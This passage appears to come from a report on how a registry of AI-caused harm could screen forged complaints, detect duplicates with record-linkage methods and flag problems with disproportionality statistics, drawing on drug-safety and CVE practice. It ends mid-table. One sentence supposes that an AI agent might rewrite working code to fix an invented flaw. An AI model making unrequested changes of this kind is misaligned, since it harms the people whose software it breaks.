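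*Large language models as medical code selectors* describes another test, on shorter texts, in which 33 models chose codes for 437 clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese from candidates supplied by a search engine. Against human annotations, 28 of the models scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) with recall (the share of correct codes that the model finds). A long, angry complaint is harder to code than a phrase, so before relying on a model, a registry should have people code a few hundred of its own reports and compare their codes with the model's.

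### Which product is the report about?

The name on a medicine's box usually identifies the product in a report. A person who complains about a bank's chatbot knows the bank's name but probably not whose model the chatbot uses. Dozens of other companies may use the same model, each with its own instructions, data and filters.

Existing catalogues record little of this. When Agarwal and Nene compared them in 2024, the AI Incident Database had fields for the developer and the deployer but not for the system's name, though AIAAIC did have a name field.

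A registry should record the app and the model separately and count complaints by each, much as drug safety distinguishes a brand from its active ingredient. Suppose ten apps use the same model and each draws four complaints about dangerous medical advice. Four complaints are too few to make any one app stand out, but the model has forty. If instead the fault lies in the instructions that one company gave its chatbot, a count by model mixes complaints about that chatbot with those about nine harmless apps.

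Vulnerability registries already have a rule for flaws that affect several products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), products that are vulnerable because they share the same code get one identifier. If a CNA is unsure whether they share the code, it should assign separate identifiers. Engineers can settle the question by comparing code, but a registry of AI harm would usually have to ask the companies involved.

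Versions are even harder to identify. The CVE Program expects an entry to identify the affected product by details such as its name, versions or dates, and has a tag for products that exist only as online services. Users of these services often cannot see which version they are using. Even regulated products can change while keeping the same name. Li and colleagues note that the FDA lets makers of AI medical devices specify certain model updates in advance and then make them without a new submission.

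An injured user who doesn't know the model version can still give a date. If the provider keeps a public update log, registry staff can work out the version from the date, and complaints that start the day after an update will stand out. Without a log, staff have to ask the provider. Reports marked "model unknown" should still count as valid, because rejecting them would exclude most people who use AI through someone else's product.

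### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

All these requirements concern what a report contains, and an AI tool can supply the content. In July 2026 a new account on GitHub published 55 descriptions of vulnerabilities. Many were about SQLite, a database program that runs inside many other programs, and the rest were about an image library and an audio library. Berger (2026), who works for the software security company JFrog, reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that 54 were invented. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

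At least some of the invented vulnerabilities became official CVE entries. The NVD marked SQLite entries as critical, and CISA, which adds its own data to CVE entries, agreed. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave one of them the maximum severity score of 10, then lowered it to 7.6.

Berger examined six of the SQLite entries. Two attributed the flaw to functions that did not exist in the version they named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that was 2,706 lines long. A fourth described a fix in a later release, but the file in question had not changed between the two releases. The descriptions came with demonstrations that supposedly triggered the flaws. When JFrog ran them, none caused a crash, and some were not valid input.

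Several people could have stopped these entries:

- **The submitter's first contact was with MITRE.** Anyone can request an identifier through its public form, and Berger notes that there is no real identity check. MITRE asks submitters to name the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is real. A program that looked up the named functions and line numbers in SQLite's public code would have caught three of the six within seconds.
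- **MITRE could have asked SQLite.** Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, wrote that it never did. Richard Hipp leads SQLite's development. The CVE Program normally expects a CNA to make an effort to notify the supplier, but exempts bodies of last resort, such as MITRE in this case, when the supplier is not itself a CNA.
- **MITRE could have run the demonstrations.** This would have exposed all six, at the cost of building the right version of the program. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that CNAs handling other people's software often lack the money, the equipment or the details to do so, and therefore work on an honour system.
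- **The NVD could have checked the entries before scoring them.** Its analysts used to examine each one by hand but stopped doing so in depth in February 2024. According to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, the backlog passed 27,000 entries by the end of 2025.

The CVE Program also tells CNAs to assign an identifier when they cannot reach a clear decision, so that people can discuss the issue. That rule works badly when doubtful reports take no effort to produce.

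Outsiders quickly spotted the invented flaws. Hipp began receiving emails from security analysts on 29 July, and two days later MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch. But SQLite is unusually well known, and an invented flaw in an obscure program might stay listed much longer. Hipp also complained that MITRE demanded far more proof to remove an entry than to publish one.

Asking the supplier looks like the best remedy for software. It takes one email, and SQLite's developers could have recognised a missing function at once. Asking would work less well for AI harm, because a company accused of hurting someone has a reason to deny it.

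MITRE had already planned improvements for the second half of 2026, including ways to verify that a request comes from the supplier, collect better data at the start, and help staff triage claims. Verification would speed up genuine suppliers' requests but would not by itself stop fabricated reports from other people. Better data at the start would help more if MITRE used it to run automatic checks like the function lookup.

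How much a registry needs to verify depends on what a single false report can cause. An invented drug report adds one to a count, and experts read the cases before anyone changes a warning label. But companies may start work on a patch as soon as an invented CVE entry appears, and Berger warns that an AI agent might rewrite working code to fix a flaw that does not exist. Vulnerability registries therefore need to verify entries before publishing them. A registry of AI harm can accept unverified complaints, as drug agencies do, as long as it labels them as unverified and prevents any one person from sending hundreds.

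### Gates and the people they exclude

A gate is a condition a reporter must meet before the registry accepts a report. The table compares six gates by their likely effect on the SQLite inventions and by the people they would exclude from a registry of AI harm.

| Gate | Effect on the SQLite inventions | Whom it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible proof | Stops them, if someone runs the proof | Almost every injured user |
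| Verified identity | Might deter the submitter | Employees who fear dismissal; victims of intimate or embarrassing harm |
| Track record | Delays them, since the account was new | First-time reporters, including most injured users |
| Limit per account | Holds back most of the 55, unless the submitter opens more accounts | Clinics, unions and charities that report for many people |
| Refundable deposit | Might deter the submitter | People with little money |
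| No payment for reports | None, because MITRE pays nothing anyway | Few injured users, but some professional researchers |

The evidence is strongest for requiring reproducible proof, since every entry JFrog tested failed. But the invented reports already included demonstrations, and a form that only required one would have accepted them, so a person or program has to run the demonstration.

An injured user has nothing comparable to offer. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day, and the provider may have replaced the model since. The nearest substitute is a record that the provider can confirm. The user could submit the conversation's identifier and give the provider permission to confirm the text and the model version. This would catch a faked log, but it works only if the record still exists and the provider is willing to find it, which it may not be. A registry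 should count confirmation in a report's favour, but should not hold a lack of confirmation against it.

A registry can confirm that a reporter exists without publishing a name, for example by sending a message to an email address or phone number. AIAAIC already keeps its contributors' details private, according to Agarwal and Nene. Email addresses are easy to create in bulk, so checking them slows a determined forger but doesn't stop one. Requiring a passport would stop more forgers, but it would probably also deter many of the people with the most sensitive complaints, since fear of exposure already keeps some people from reporting.

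Track records and limits suit vulnerability registries better than registries of harm, because the same researchers report to vulnerability registries repeatedly. Even there, a limit can block good reports. Curl received 45 claims from Anthropic's scanner, nearly all of them useful, and a cap of ten would have held back most of them. A registry of harm could cap only unknown accounts and exempt organisations it has checked.

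Deposits are a poor way to screen reports. If a vulnerability registry charged a $20 deposit and refunded it only for confirmed vulnerabilities, reporters would lose an average of $17 per report at curl's April confirmation rate of about 15%. Refunding deposits for ordinary bugs too would be fairer, but staff would then have to assess every report carefully enough to decide who gets a refund, which is the work the deposit was supposed to save. A registry of harm usually cannot establish whether a complaint is true, so it would have no fair basis for keeping anyone's deposit.

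The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC don't pay for reports, so they can't end payment as curl did, a change whose effect was unclear. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard of submitters, which encourages people to submit more incidents. If invented submissions became a problem there, the editors could rank people by how many of their reports pass review.

### Why detecting AI-written text does not help

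A registry that screens out reports because they seem AI-written can lose valid ones. JFrog ran the 55 descriptions through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether text is AI-generated, and all of them appeared to be. One described a real bug, and a registry that relied on the detector would have rejected it with the rest.

Such a filter could exclude many reports of real bugs, as SQLite's other reports show. According to the blogger Vivian Voss, the project received a rush of AI-aided bug reports after its release of 9 April 2026, and one of the patch releases that followed mostly fixed bugs that AI had found.

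Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be bad at identifying invented reports if honest people also use AI to write. Suppose a registry of AI harm receives 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are invented, all with AI. Of the 900 people with genuine complaints, 720 used a chatbot to help with the wording. The detector would flag 820 complaints, of which 100 (12%) are invented. If the registry rejected every flagged complaint, it would lose more than seven genuine complaints for each invented one. Real detectors also make mistakes, and a forger can reword a text until it passes.

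Checking a report's claims is more useful than checking its style. Hipp wrote that SUSE, another Linux company, ran many of the invented SQLite entries through Claude, which classified them as fabricated. Staff can confirm such a result by looking up the function or line number cited in the entry. For a complaint about a chatbot, a program could check whether the named app existed on the given date and offered the feature described. Such checks catch careless inventions, but a forger who looks up the facts first will pass them.

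## How can a registry tell that several reports describe one event?

After a registry accepts and codes a report, it must check whether it already holds another report of the same event. Duplicates arise when a patient and a drug's maker both report a reaction, when several manufacturers each submit the same case from a medical journal, or when a follow-up arrives under a new case number.

Estimates of how common duplicates are vary widely. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 2.5% for VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010, which covers only the half that contained enough information to check. The share can be much higher among the reports that experts read when they investigate one problem. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2,297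 reports behind twelve FDA safety reviews. Of these, 901 described just 237 cases, so counting every report as a separate case would have overstated the true total of 1,633 by about 40%. The share of duplicates in each review ranged from zero to 94%.

Searching for identical entries would have missed most of these duplicates. The FDA researchers compared seven items: age, sex, country, suspected drugs, other drugs, coded symptoms, and whether the outcome was serious. All seven matched in 39 of the 237 sets (16%). Sex matched in 94% of the sets and coded symptoms in 29%.

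Panajotovikj and Mestres loosened exact matching slightly for their database counts, allowing one missing entry or a one-character difference in one of three fields. But their rule also treats a field that is blank in both reports as a match, so two reports with very little information can be wrongly counted as duplicates.

### Five billion pairs

Suppose an AI registry holds 100,000 reports. Comparing every pair means 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion, comparisons. If a matching method wrongly matches one unrelated pair in a million, it will produce about 5,000 wrong matches. If 5,000 events each appear in two reports, about half of the method's matches will be wrong even if it finds all 5,000 true pairs.

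With a million complaints and the same share of duplicates, there would be 50,000 true pairs and about 500,000 wrong matches, so only one match in eleven would be right. This is because wrong matches grow with the square of the registry's size, while true pairs grow only in proportion to it. A flood of reports therefore makes duplicates harder to identify even if the share of duplicates stays the same.

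Blocking cuts the number of comparisons by pairing only reports that share some feature. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre compares two reports only if they share at least one active ingredient and each lists a reaction in the same broad MedDRA class, such as heart disorders. An AI registry could compare only reports that involve the same app and the same broad type of harm. If this divided the 100,000 complaints into 200 blocks of 500, about 25 million pairs would remain, or 0.5% of the original number.

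Real blocks vary more in size. If half the complaints concern one chatbot and the registry blocks only by product, that chatbot's block alone contains 1.25 billion pairs. Blocking can also miss true duplicates, because the program never compares reports from different blocks. For example, a daughter may name the app her father used, while his clinic names the model behind it. The registry should therefore compare two reports if they share either the app or the model.

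For a registry of this size, wrong matches are a harder problem than computing power. The Uppsala centre's duplicate detection program, vigiMatch, compares about a billion pairs a second on one large cloud server, according to Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. At that speed, 5 billion pairs would take five seconds. Blocking helps less with wrong matches than with computing time, since unrelated reports that look alike usually concern the same product and the same harm.

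### Scoring a pair

The technique behind vigiMatch's scores is called record linkage. Its standard form comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. It uses two probabilities for each field: *m*, the chance that the field agrees if both reports describe the same event, and *u*, the chance that it agrees if they are unrelated. *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* gives the resulting scores, here with base-2 logarithms:

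Agreement: log₂(*m* / *u*)

Disagreement: log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

The program adds up the scores for all fields and compares the total with a threshold.

Suppose true duplicates agree on a field 95% of the time, so *m* is 0.95. If unrelated reports agree on it only 1% of the time, agreement scores 6.6 points and disagreement scores −4.3. If unrelated reports agree half the time, as they roughly do on sex, agreement scores only 0.9, but disagreement still scores −3.3. A match on sex is therefore weak evidence that two reports concern the same person, while a mismatch is much stronger evidence that they don't. Matches on country can be just as uninformative, since about 65% of the cases in FAERS come from the United States, according to *A Standardized Dataset of a Spontaneous Adverse Event Reporting System*.

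If the fields are independent, each point doubles the odds that a pair is a true duplicate. In the example registry, only one pair in a million is a true duplicate, so a pair needs about 20 points to reach even odds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A score of 27 would put the probability above 99%. In the registry with a million complaints, even odds would require about 23 points, so a threshold that works today may be too low after a flood of reports.

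Fellegi and Sunter allowed three decisions about a pair of records, which were to link them, keep them separate, or mark them as a possible link for review. According to *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, the best procedure in their framework holds the rates of wrong links and missed links at chosen levels while leaving as few pairs as possible for review. An AI registry might automatically merge pairs scoring above 27 and have staff read those between 17 and 27. A registry of harm should probably set the upper threshold high, because a wrong merge removes a harmed person from the count.

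### Why a rare match counts for more

Using a single *u* for each field gives every match on that field the same weight, even though two reports that both name an obscure drug are more likely to be duplicates than two that both name aspirin. *Probabilistic record linkage* illustrates this with surnames. In its example files, agreement on "Smith" multiplies the odds of a true match by 1.6, and agreement on the rarer "Sayers" by 5.

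The hit-miss model, which Copas and Hilton introduced in 1990, gives every value its own score. It assumes that each event has one true value for each field and that reporters copy it imperfectly. A report may contain the true value (a hit), a random value drawn from the database as a whole (a miss), or nothing (a blank). Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, adapted the model to VigiBase, with these scores:

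Match: log₂(1 − *c*(1 − *β*) / (1 − *b*)²) − log₂ *β*

Mismatch: log₂ *c* − 2 log₂(1 − *b*)

Blank in either report: 0

Here *β* is how common the matching value is among reports that fill in the field, *b* is the share of reports that leave it blank, *a* is the chance of a miss, and *c* = *a*(2 − *a* − 2*b*). When misses are rare, a match scores roughly −log₂ *β*. A match on a value found in one report in 1,000 then scores about 10 points, and a match on a value found in half of all reports scores about 1.

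In VigiBase, a match on Iceland as the reporting country scored 18.5 points, while a match on the United States scored only 1.0. A match on aspirin scored 4.8, and a match on the rarest drugs scored more than 20. A mismatch on a drug subtracted 2.3 points, but a mismatch on a reaction subtracted only 0.7, because two people often choose different terms for the same reaction. Norén had just 38 groups of known duplicates, but the model needed them only to estimate how often reporters make errors. It took the frequencies of drugs, countries and reactions from the whole database.

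For ages and dates, Norén also allowed for errors that produce small differences. The dates 30 December 1999 and 2 January 2000 differ in day, month and year, but the pair still earns 3.2 points because the dates are only three days apart.

A second addition corrects for fields that tend to match together. Suppose a drug appears in one report in 1,000 and a reaction in one in 500. Matches on both would score about 10 + 9 = 19 points. But if the drug often causes the reaction, and one in eight reports of the drug mentions it, the second match is much less surprising and should add only about 3 points (log₂ 8), for a total of about 13. Norén makes this correction by subtracting the information component (IC), which measures how much more often two items appear together than chance would predict.

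Norén tested the model on 1,559 Norwegian reports that included 19 known duplicate pairs. It flagged 17 pairs, 12 of them known duplicates, for a recall of 63% (12 of 19) and a precision of 71% (12 of 17). The highest-scoring pair was not on the list of known duplicates, but the Norwegian centre confirmed that two doctors at one hospital had reported the same case. Six of the seven drugs matched, although the ages were 50 and 51, the dates were ten days apart, and none of the reactions matched. Counting this pair as a duplicate raised the precision to at least 76%.

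Three of the other flagged pairs were definitely not duplicates. They came from a dentist who reported the same reaction to the same drug in several patients, all with the same onset date. The seven duplicates that the model missed contained too little information, with ages, dates and outcomes often blank. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also have flagged an unmanageable number of wrong pairs.

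### The new vigiMatch

The Uppsala centre has for more than a decade used a version of the hit-miss model that Barrett and colleagues call vigiMatch2017. Its proposed successor, vigiMatch2025, still compares sex, age, onset date, drugs and reactions, and corrects for drugs and reactions that tend to appear together. It no longer uses patients' initials, which VigiBase has stopped storing, or the outcome, which often changes between a first report and its follow-up. It also drops the score for a matching country, because that score made it too easy for reports from countries with few reports to qualify as duplicates.

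One new feature compares all the dates in two reports, including those in the free text. The program marks each date on a calendar running from 1900 to 2050, spreads each mark over seven days so that nearby dates count as a partial match, and measures how much the two calendars overlap. Another new feature checks whether one report cites the other's case number. These citations help, but a preliminary check found that only 76% of the linked pairs were true duplicates.

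The new version calculates how common each drug and reaction is within the reporting country. A malaria drug may be rare worldwide but routine in one African country, where two unrelated reports can easily mention it. The old version treated that match as strong evidence of a duplicate. In one African country with 19,042 reports, it flagged 42,933 pairs, and deleting the suspected duplicates would have removed 30% of the country's reports. A doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no true duplicates. The new version flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 checked were duplicates. These samples are small, but deleting the reports flagged by the old version would clearly have removed many genuine ones. AI registries could make the same mistake with a local bank's app, whose name is rare worldwide but common among complaints from one town.

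vigiMatch2025 combines the features with a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights to separate known duplicates from known non-duplicates by the widest possible margin, so the pairs that are hardest to tell apart influence the weights most. Barrett and colleagues trained one model for drugs and another for vaccines, using their own labelled pairs and millions of random pairs. Because the score is a simple sum, staff can see which features caused a match.

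They measured recall mainly on duplicates that regulators in the United States, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had confirmed. To measure precision, they ran each program on random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 pairs, and a doctor judged the flagged pairs.

| Method | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| vigiMatch2017, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| vigiMatch2025, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
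| vigiMatch2025, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The new program for drug reports had higher recall than the old one on every test set, even when the researchers switched off the case-number feature. The gain in precision is less certain because, with 100 pairs per method, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points either way. Perfect recall was impossible because the VigiBase records of some confirmed duplicates contain too little information for even a human to recognise them.

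The vaccine and drug programs made mistakes at about the same rate, between two and three per billion pairs. The vaccine program flagged 8 wrong pairs in 3.2 billion, and the drug program flagged 46 in 20.5 billion. The vaccine program's precision was much higher because true duplicates were about eleven times as common among the vaccine pairs. This was largely an effect of size, as in the five-billion-pair example, since the study included 1.8 million vaccine reports and 27 million drug reports. If the drug sample is representative, running the drug program on all 27 million reports would flag about 950,000 true pairs and 800,000 wrong ones.

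Vaccines still pose a particular problem because mass campaigns produce similar reports about different people. If a school vaccinates its twelve-year-olds on one day and two girls develop a fever that evening, their reports will agree on age, sex, vaccine, date and reaction but describe two children. The old version mistook so many such reports for duplicates that the Uppsala centre stopped using it for vaccines. The new vaccine program gives less weight to matches on age and sex, and penalises a mismatch on sex much more heavily. But Barrett and colleagues excluded Covid-19 vaccine reports, so the study doesn't show how well the program would handle the largest vaccination campaign.

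### Three pairs of AI complaints

A faulty chatbot update can have the same effect as a vaccination campaign, because thousands of people may get the same bad answer on the same day. The table scores three pairs of complaints about insulin advice in the registry of 100,000 reports, using *m* = 0.95 for every field. The percentages are made-up probabilities that two unrelated complaints agree.

| Field | One overdose, reported by a daughter and a clinic | Two people, one faulty update | One text, reworded with new details |
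|---|---|---|---|
| App (10%) | Same: +3.2 | Same: +3.2 | Same: +3.2 |
| Type of harm (2%) | Same: +5.6 | Same: +5.6 | Same: +5.6 |
| Date (0.5%) | Same: +7.6 | Same: +7.6 | Different: −4.3 |
| Age (2%) | Same: +5.6 | Different: −4.3 | Different: −4.3 |
| Sex (50%) | Same: +0.9 | Same: +0.9 | Same: +0.9 |
| **Total** | **22.9** | **13.0** | **1.1** |

A pair needs 20 points for even odds of being a duplicate, so the first pair has a nearly 90% chance of being one, and the second almost certainly isn't. But if the two people harmed by the update were the same age, their pair would also score 22.9, and the registry might merge reports about two different victims.

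Correcting for correlated fields reduces this risk. Suppose a tenth of the app's complaints about insulin advice date from the day of the update. A match on that date should then score 3.2 instead of 7.6, and the pair's total falls to 18.6. Unfortunately, the total for the daughter and the clinic does the same if their case dates from that day. Both pairs would go to staff, who would need other evidence to tell them apart. The best evidence would be the conversation's identifier, since two users are very unlikely to share one. Staff could also ask the daughter whether her father's clinic has filed a report.

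The third pair shows how easily an AI tool can defeat this method. If someone asks a language model for 300 versions of a complaint and the model changes only the wording, the coded fields still match and the program finds the copies. If the model also changes the ages and dates, the score falls to 1.1, the same as for two strangers with similar complaints. Comparing the texts may reveal a shared template, but staff still have to find out where it came from. If one person submitted a single real event 300 times, the registry should merge the reports. If a forger invented 300 victims, the registry should count none of them. If a patients' group gave its members a sample letter and 300 people with real complaints used it, the registry should keep the reports separate, because merging them would erase 299 events.

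### Comparing the stories

Much of what distinguishes two complaints appears only in their text, not in the coded fields. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Janiczak and colleagues tested this on the FDA reports with Sentence-BERT, a small language model designed for such comparisons. The median similarity was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of non-duplicates. A cutoff of 0.72 caught 96% of the duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

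In a whole database with 5 billion pairs, that 6% would be 300 million wrong matches. Most of the random pairs were also easy to tell apart because they came from different safety reviews and so concerned different drugs and reactions. When the researchers compared only reports from the same review, the median similarity of non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A cutoff of 0.76 then caught 92% of the duplicate pairs but wrongly flagged 30% of the others. At that rate, a registry comparing 1,000 complaints about one chatbot's insulin advice would wrongly flag about 150,000 pairs.

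Embeddings should therefore work better as one piece of evidence among several. They may help catch reworded copies, because the same story told in different words should have a similar embedding. But two people who received the same bad advice also have similar stories, and embeddings alone cannot distinguish their reports from two reports by one person.

Another approach is to extract facts from a report's text and add them to its record. Janiczak and colleagues found an age or sex that was missing from the coded fields in the text of 120 reports. Filling in these gaps made the ages agree in 34 more sets of duplicates and the sexes in 28 more. A program could do the same on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an entry in the US health department's list of AI projects, describes a program that extracts clinical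 details from the text of FAERS reports and uses them alongside the coded fields to link records. The entry lists the program as still in "implementation and assessment".

Large language models can compare two complaints and explain why they might describe different people, but comparing billions of pairs this way would cost far too much. Barrett and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using such a model as a second check on the pairs vigiMatch flags. Many of the pairs wrongly flagged in their study were related in some other way, which is hard to detect by simply adding up scores.

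Suppose record linkage flags 10,000 pairs of reports and 54% are true duplicates. If a language model keeps 90% of the true duplicates and rejects 80% of the wrong pairs, 4,860 true and 920 wrong pairs remain. Precision rises from 54% to 84%, but the registry loses 540 true duplicates. These error rates are made up, so a registry should measure its own on pairs that staff have already judged, including pairs of reports about different people harmed by the same fault.

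### Same report, same event or same cause?

Finding a match does not settle what to do with it, because two reports can be related in different ways. Ek, Nystrom and colleagues, in *A Variation on the Hit-Miss Model*, separate two tasks: removing exact copies that refer to one event, and merging records that describe the same thing but contain different information. Registries also need to recognise separate events with a common cause. What they should do with each depends on what they count:

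| Relationship | Example | Registry of AI harm | Vulnerability registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same report | Someone submits a form twice | Keep one copy in the count | Keep one copy in the count |
| Same event | A daughter and a clinic report one overdose | Merge into one case | Rarely arises, since entries describe flaws |
| Same root cause | One faulty update harms 50 people | Link 50 separate cases | Put all reports of the flaw under one entry |

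Merging two reports of the same event should preserve what each reporter knew. A patient's daughter may describe his confusion that evening, and the clinic may supply the dose and his blood sugar. Kiguba and colleagues describe how drug agencies combine such reports into a master report, by adding details to an existing report or writing a new one. The master report lists the reference numbers of the originals, which stay in the database for auditing but no longer count as cases. If the originals conflict, staff should ask the reporters to clarify.

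Merging becomes riskier with more than two reports. Suppose three people aged 40, 41 and 42 complain about the same app on the same day, and the program accepts age differences of up to one year. The second report matches both the first and the third, but those two don't match each other. A program that merges every chain of matches would combine all three people's reports into one. When Barrett and colleagues counted how many reports would remain without duplicates, they avoided this by requiring every report in a group to match every other. AI registries should do the same, and should make merges easy to undo.

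A registry of harm should keep cases with the same root cause separate, because part of its purpose is to record how many people were harmed. When Discord mistakenly banned more than 8,000 users, each ban was a separate event, and a single record of the moderation fault could link them. Links are also useful when several reports come from one source. The Norwegian dentist's patients were different people, but Norén notes that a cluster of reports from one person is usually weaker evidence than reports from independent sources. Linking these reports to the dentist would let analysts count every patient and see that only one person had made the observations.

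In a vulnerability registry, engineers can often test whether two reports describe the same flaw by fixing the one in the first report and rerunning the second report's demonstration. If the demonstration still works, at least one flaw remains.

A registry of AI harm usually can't run such a test. When 50 complaints about insulin advice arrive in a week, staff can see that the complaints share an app, a model and a type of harm, but not whether they share a cause. The model may have changed, the app's maker may have rewritten its instructions, or a news story may have prompted people to report older events. Staff can link the complaints provisionally and record the reason, such as "same app, same advice, after the 3 June update". If the provider later shows that 20 of them came from a different fault, staff can link those 20 separately without changing the number of cases.

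## How can report counts reveal a problem when nobody knows how many people use the product?

Once a registry of AI harm has coded its reports and merged the duplicates, it can start counting. But outsiders rarely know how many people use an AI product, so they usually can't convert a count into a rate.

Disproportionality analysis doesn't need a count of users because it measures the share of a product's reports that mention a particular event. If a chatbot's user base grows tenfold, reports of every kind should also grow about tenfold, so the share that mention self-harm should stay about the same.

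Let *U* be the number of users, *h* the fraction who suffer one particular harm, *H* the fraction who suffer any harm, and *p* the chance that a victim files a report. The registry then receives *U* × *h* × *p* reports of the particular harm and *U* × *H* × *p* reports in total. Dividing the first by the second gives *h* / *H*, because the number of users and their willingness to report cancel.

This method is exact only if people report every kind of harm equally readily, and they don't. A family may report a chatbot that encouraged a suicide attempt but not one that got a train time wrong. But users of other products probably behave the same way, so comparing a harm's share of one product's reports with its share of other products' reports removes much of the distortion.

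### One assistant in a registry of 20,000 reports

Imagine an AI registry with 20,000 reports. Assistant A accounts for 1,000 of them, and 40 of those are complaints that it encouraged a user to self-harm. The other 19,000 reports cover all other products and include 190 such complaints.

| | Encouraged self-harm | Any other complaint | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40 (*a*) | 960 (*b*) | 1,000 |
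| All other products | 190 (*c*) | 18,810 (*d*) | 19,000 |
| Whole registry | 230 | 19,770 | 20,000 |

Each cell counts reports, not messages, so a complaint that quotes five dangerous replies from Assistant A adds one to *a*. *Disproportionality analysis*, the guide to pvda, a free software package for these calculations, uses the same rule when a drug and reaction appear together several times in one report.

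The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on the Yellow Card database, the British collection of suspected side effects. It divides the product's share by everyone else's:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (40 / 1,000) / (190 / 19,000) = 4% / 1% = 4.0

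Self-harm takes up four times as large a share of Assistant A's reports as of the others'. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) makes the same comparison with odds:

ROR = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*) = (40 / 960) / (190 / 18,810) = 4.1

The two results are close because self-harm accounts for a small share of the reports in both groups. They differ more when an event is common. If wrong answers made up half of one product's reports and a quarter of the reports for all other products, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

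The information component (IC), which Andrew Bate and colleagues introduced in 1998 for the WHO's database, starts from the number of reports one would expect if the product and the event had nothing to do with each other. Self-harm makes up 230 of the registry's 20,000 reports, or 1.15%. At that rate, Assistant A's 1,000 reports should include 11.5:

Expected = 1,000 × 230 / 20,000 = 11.5

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(40.5 / 12) = 1.75

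An IC of 0 means the observed count matches the expected one. Each added point doubles the ratio of observed to expected reports, so an IC of 1.75 corresponds to about 3.4 times the expected number. That ratio is lower than the PRR of 4.0 mainly because the expected count includes Assistant A's own 40 reports, while the PRR compares the assistant only with other products.

An estimate also needs a margin of error. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, an analysis of reports about a group of diabetes drugs, gives a formula for the lower end of the IC's 95% interval:

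Lower bound = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For Assistant A this is 1.75 − 0.52 − 0.01, or about 1.2. Even by this cautious estimate, the registry holds more than twice as many self-harm reports about the assistant as expected.

### Why a single strange report should not raise an alarm

Suppose a small app has 20 reports in the same registry, and a rare complaint, such as a chatbot impersonating a police officer, also has 20. The expected number of reports that combine them is 20 × 20 / 20,000 = 0.02. If one such report arrives, the observed count is 50 times the expected one. By that measure, a single report makes the app look far worse than Assistant A.

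A registry with hundreds of small apps and many rare complaints would produce ratios like this all the time. Shrinkage reduces them. The IC formula adds 0.5 to both counts, which turns 1 / 0.02 into 1.5 / 0.52, or 2.9 instead of 50. The IC is therefore 1.5, not far below Assistant A's, but its lower bound is 1.5 − 2.7 − 1.1, or about −2.3, so the data are compatible with fewer reports than expected. For Assistant A, adding 0.5 to both counts only changes the ratio from 3.5 to 3.4. Niklas Norén, Johan Hopstadius and Bate published this form of shrinkage in 2013.

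The formula also sets a minimum number of reports. However small the expected count, the lower bound cannot rise above about −0.3 with two reports, but it can reach about 0.7 with three. pvda therefore describes the added half as a built-in "rule of 3". The PRR and the ROR have no shrinkage, so the software applies the rule to them separately, by default leaving out results based on fewer than three reports.

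The FDA adopted a more elaborate version, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, which William DuMouchel and Daryl Pregibon described in 2001. It starts with the observed and expected counts for every pair of product and event in the database. It assumes that each pair has a true ratio, and that the observed count varies randomly around that ratio times the expected count, following a Poisson distribution. It then uses all the pairs to estimate how true ratios vary between pairs, and describes that variation with a mixture of two gamma distributions. Finally, it uses Bayes' theorem to combine this overall pattern with the evidence on each pair, which gives a distribution of plausible ratios for the pair. The geometric mean of that distribution is the Empirical Bayesian Geometric Mean (EBGM). The true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding the lower limit, EB05.

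In a simplified version with a single gamma distribution centred on 1, the estimate is (observed + *k*) / (expected + *k*), where a larger *k* means that true ratios cluster more tightly around 1. If *k* is estimated from the database to be 2, the police complaint's ratio falls from 50 to 3 / 2.02 = 1.5, while Assistant A's falls only from 3.5 to 42 / 13.5 = 3.1. The IC always uses a *k* of 0.5. The FDA's method uses the data to estimate how strongly to pull ratios towards 1, and the pull can be very strong. In the agency's own plot, a pair with one report and a raw ratio of 10,000 has an EBGM close to 1.

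A small AI registry would probably do better with the IC. Anyone can check it with a calculator, and it doesn't change when changes in an unrelated part of the database alter the fitted pattern.

### Where to set the threshold

A screening program needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show staff. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a 2026 study of heart and blood pressure drugs, lists the thresholds in common use. The rule for the PRR includes chi-squared, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. A value of 4 or more would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

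| Measure | Usual threshold | Assistant A | One report, 0.02 expected |
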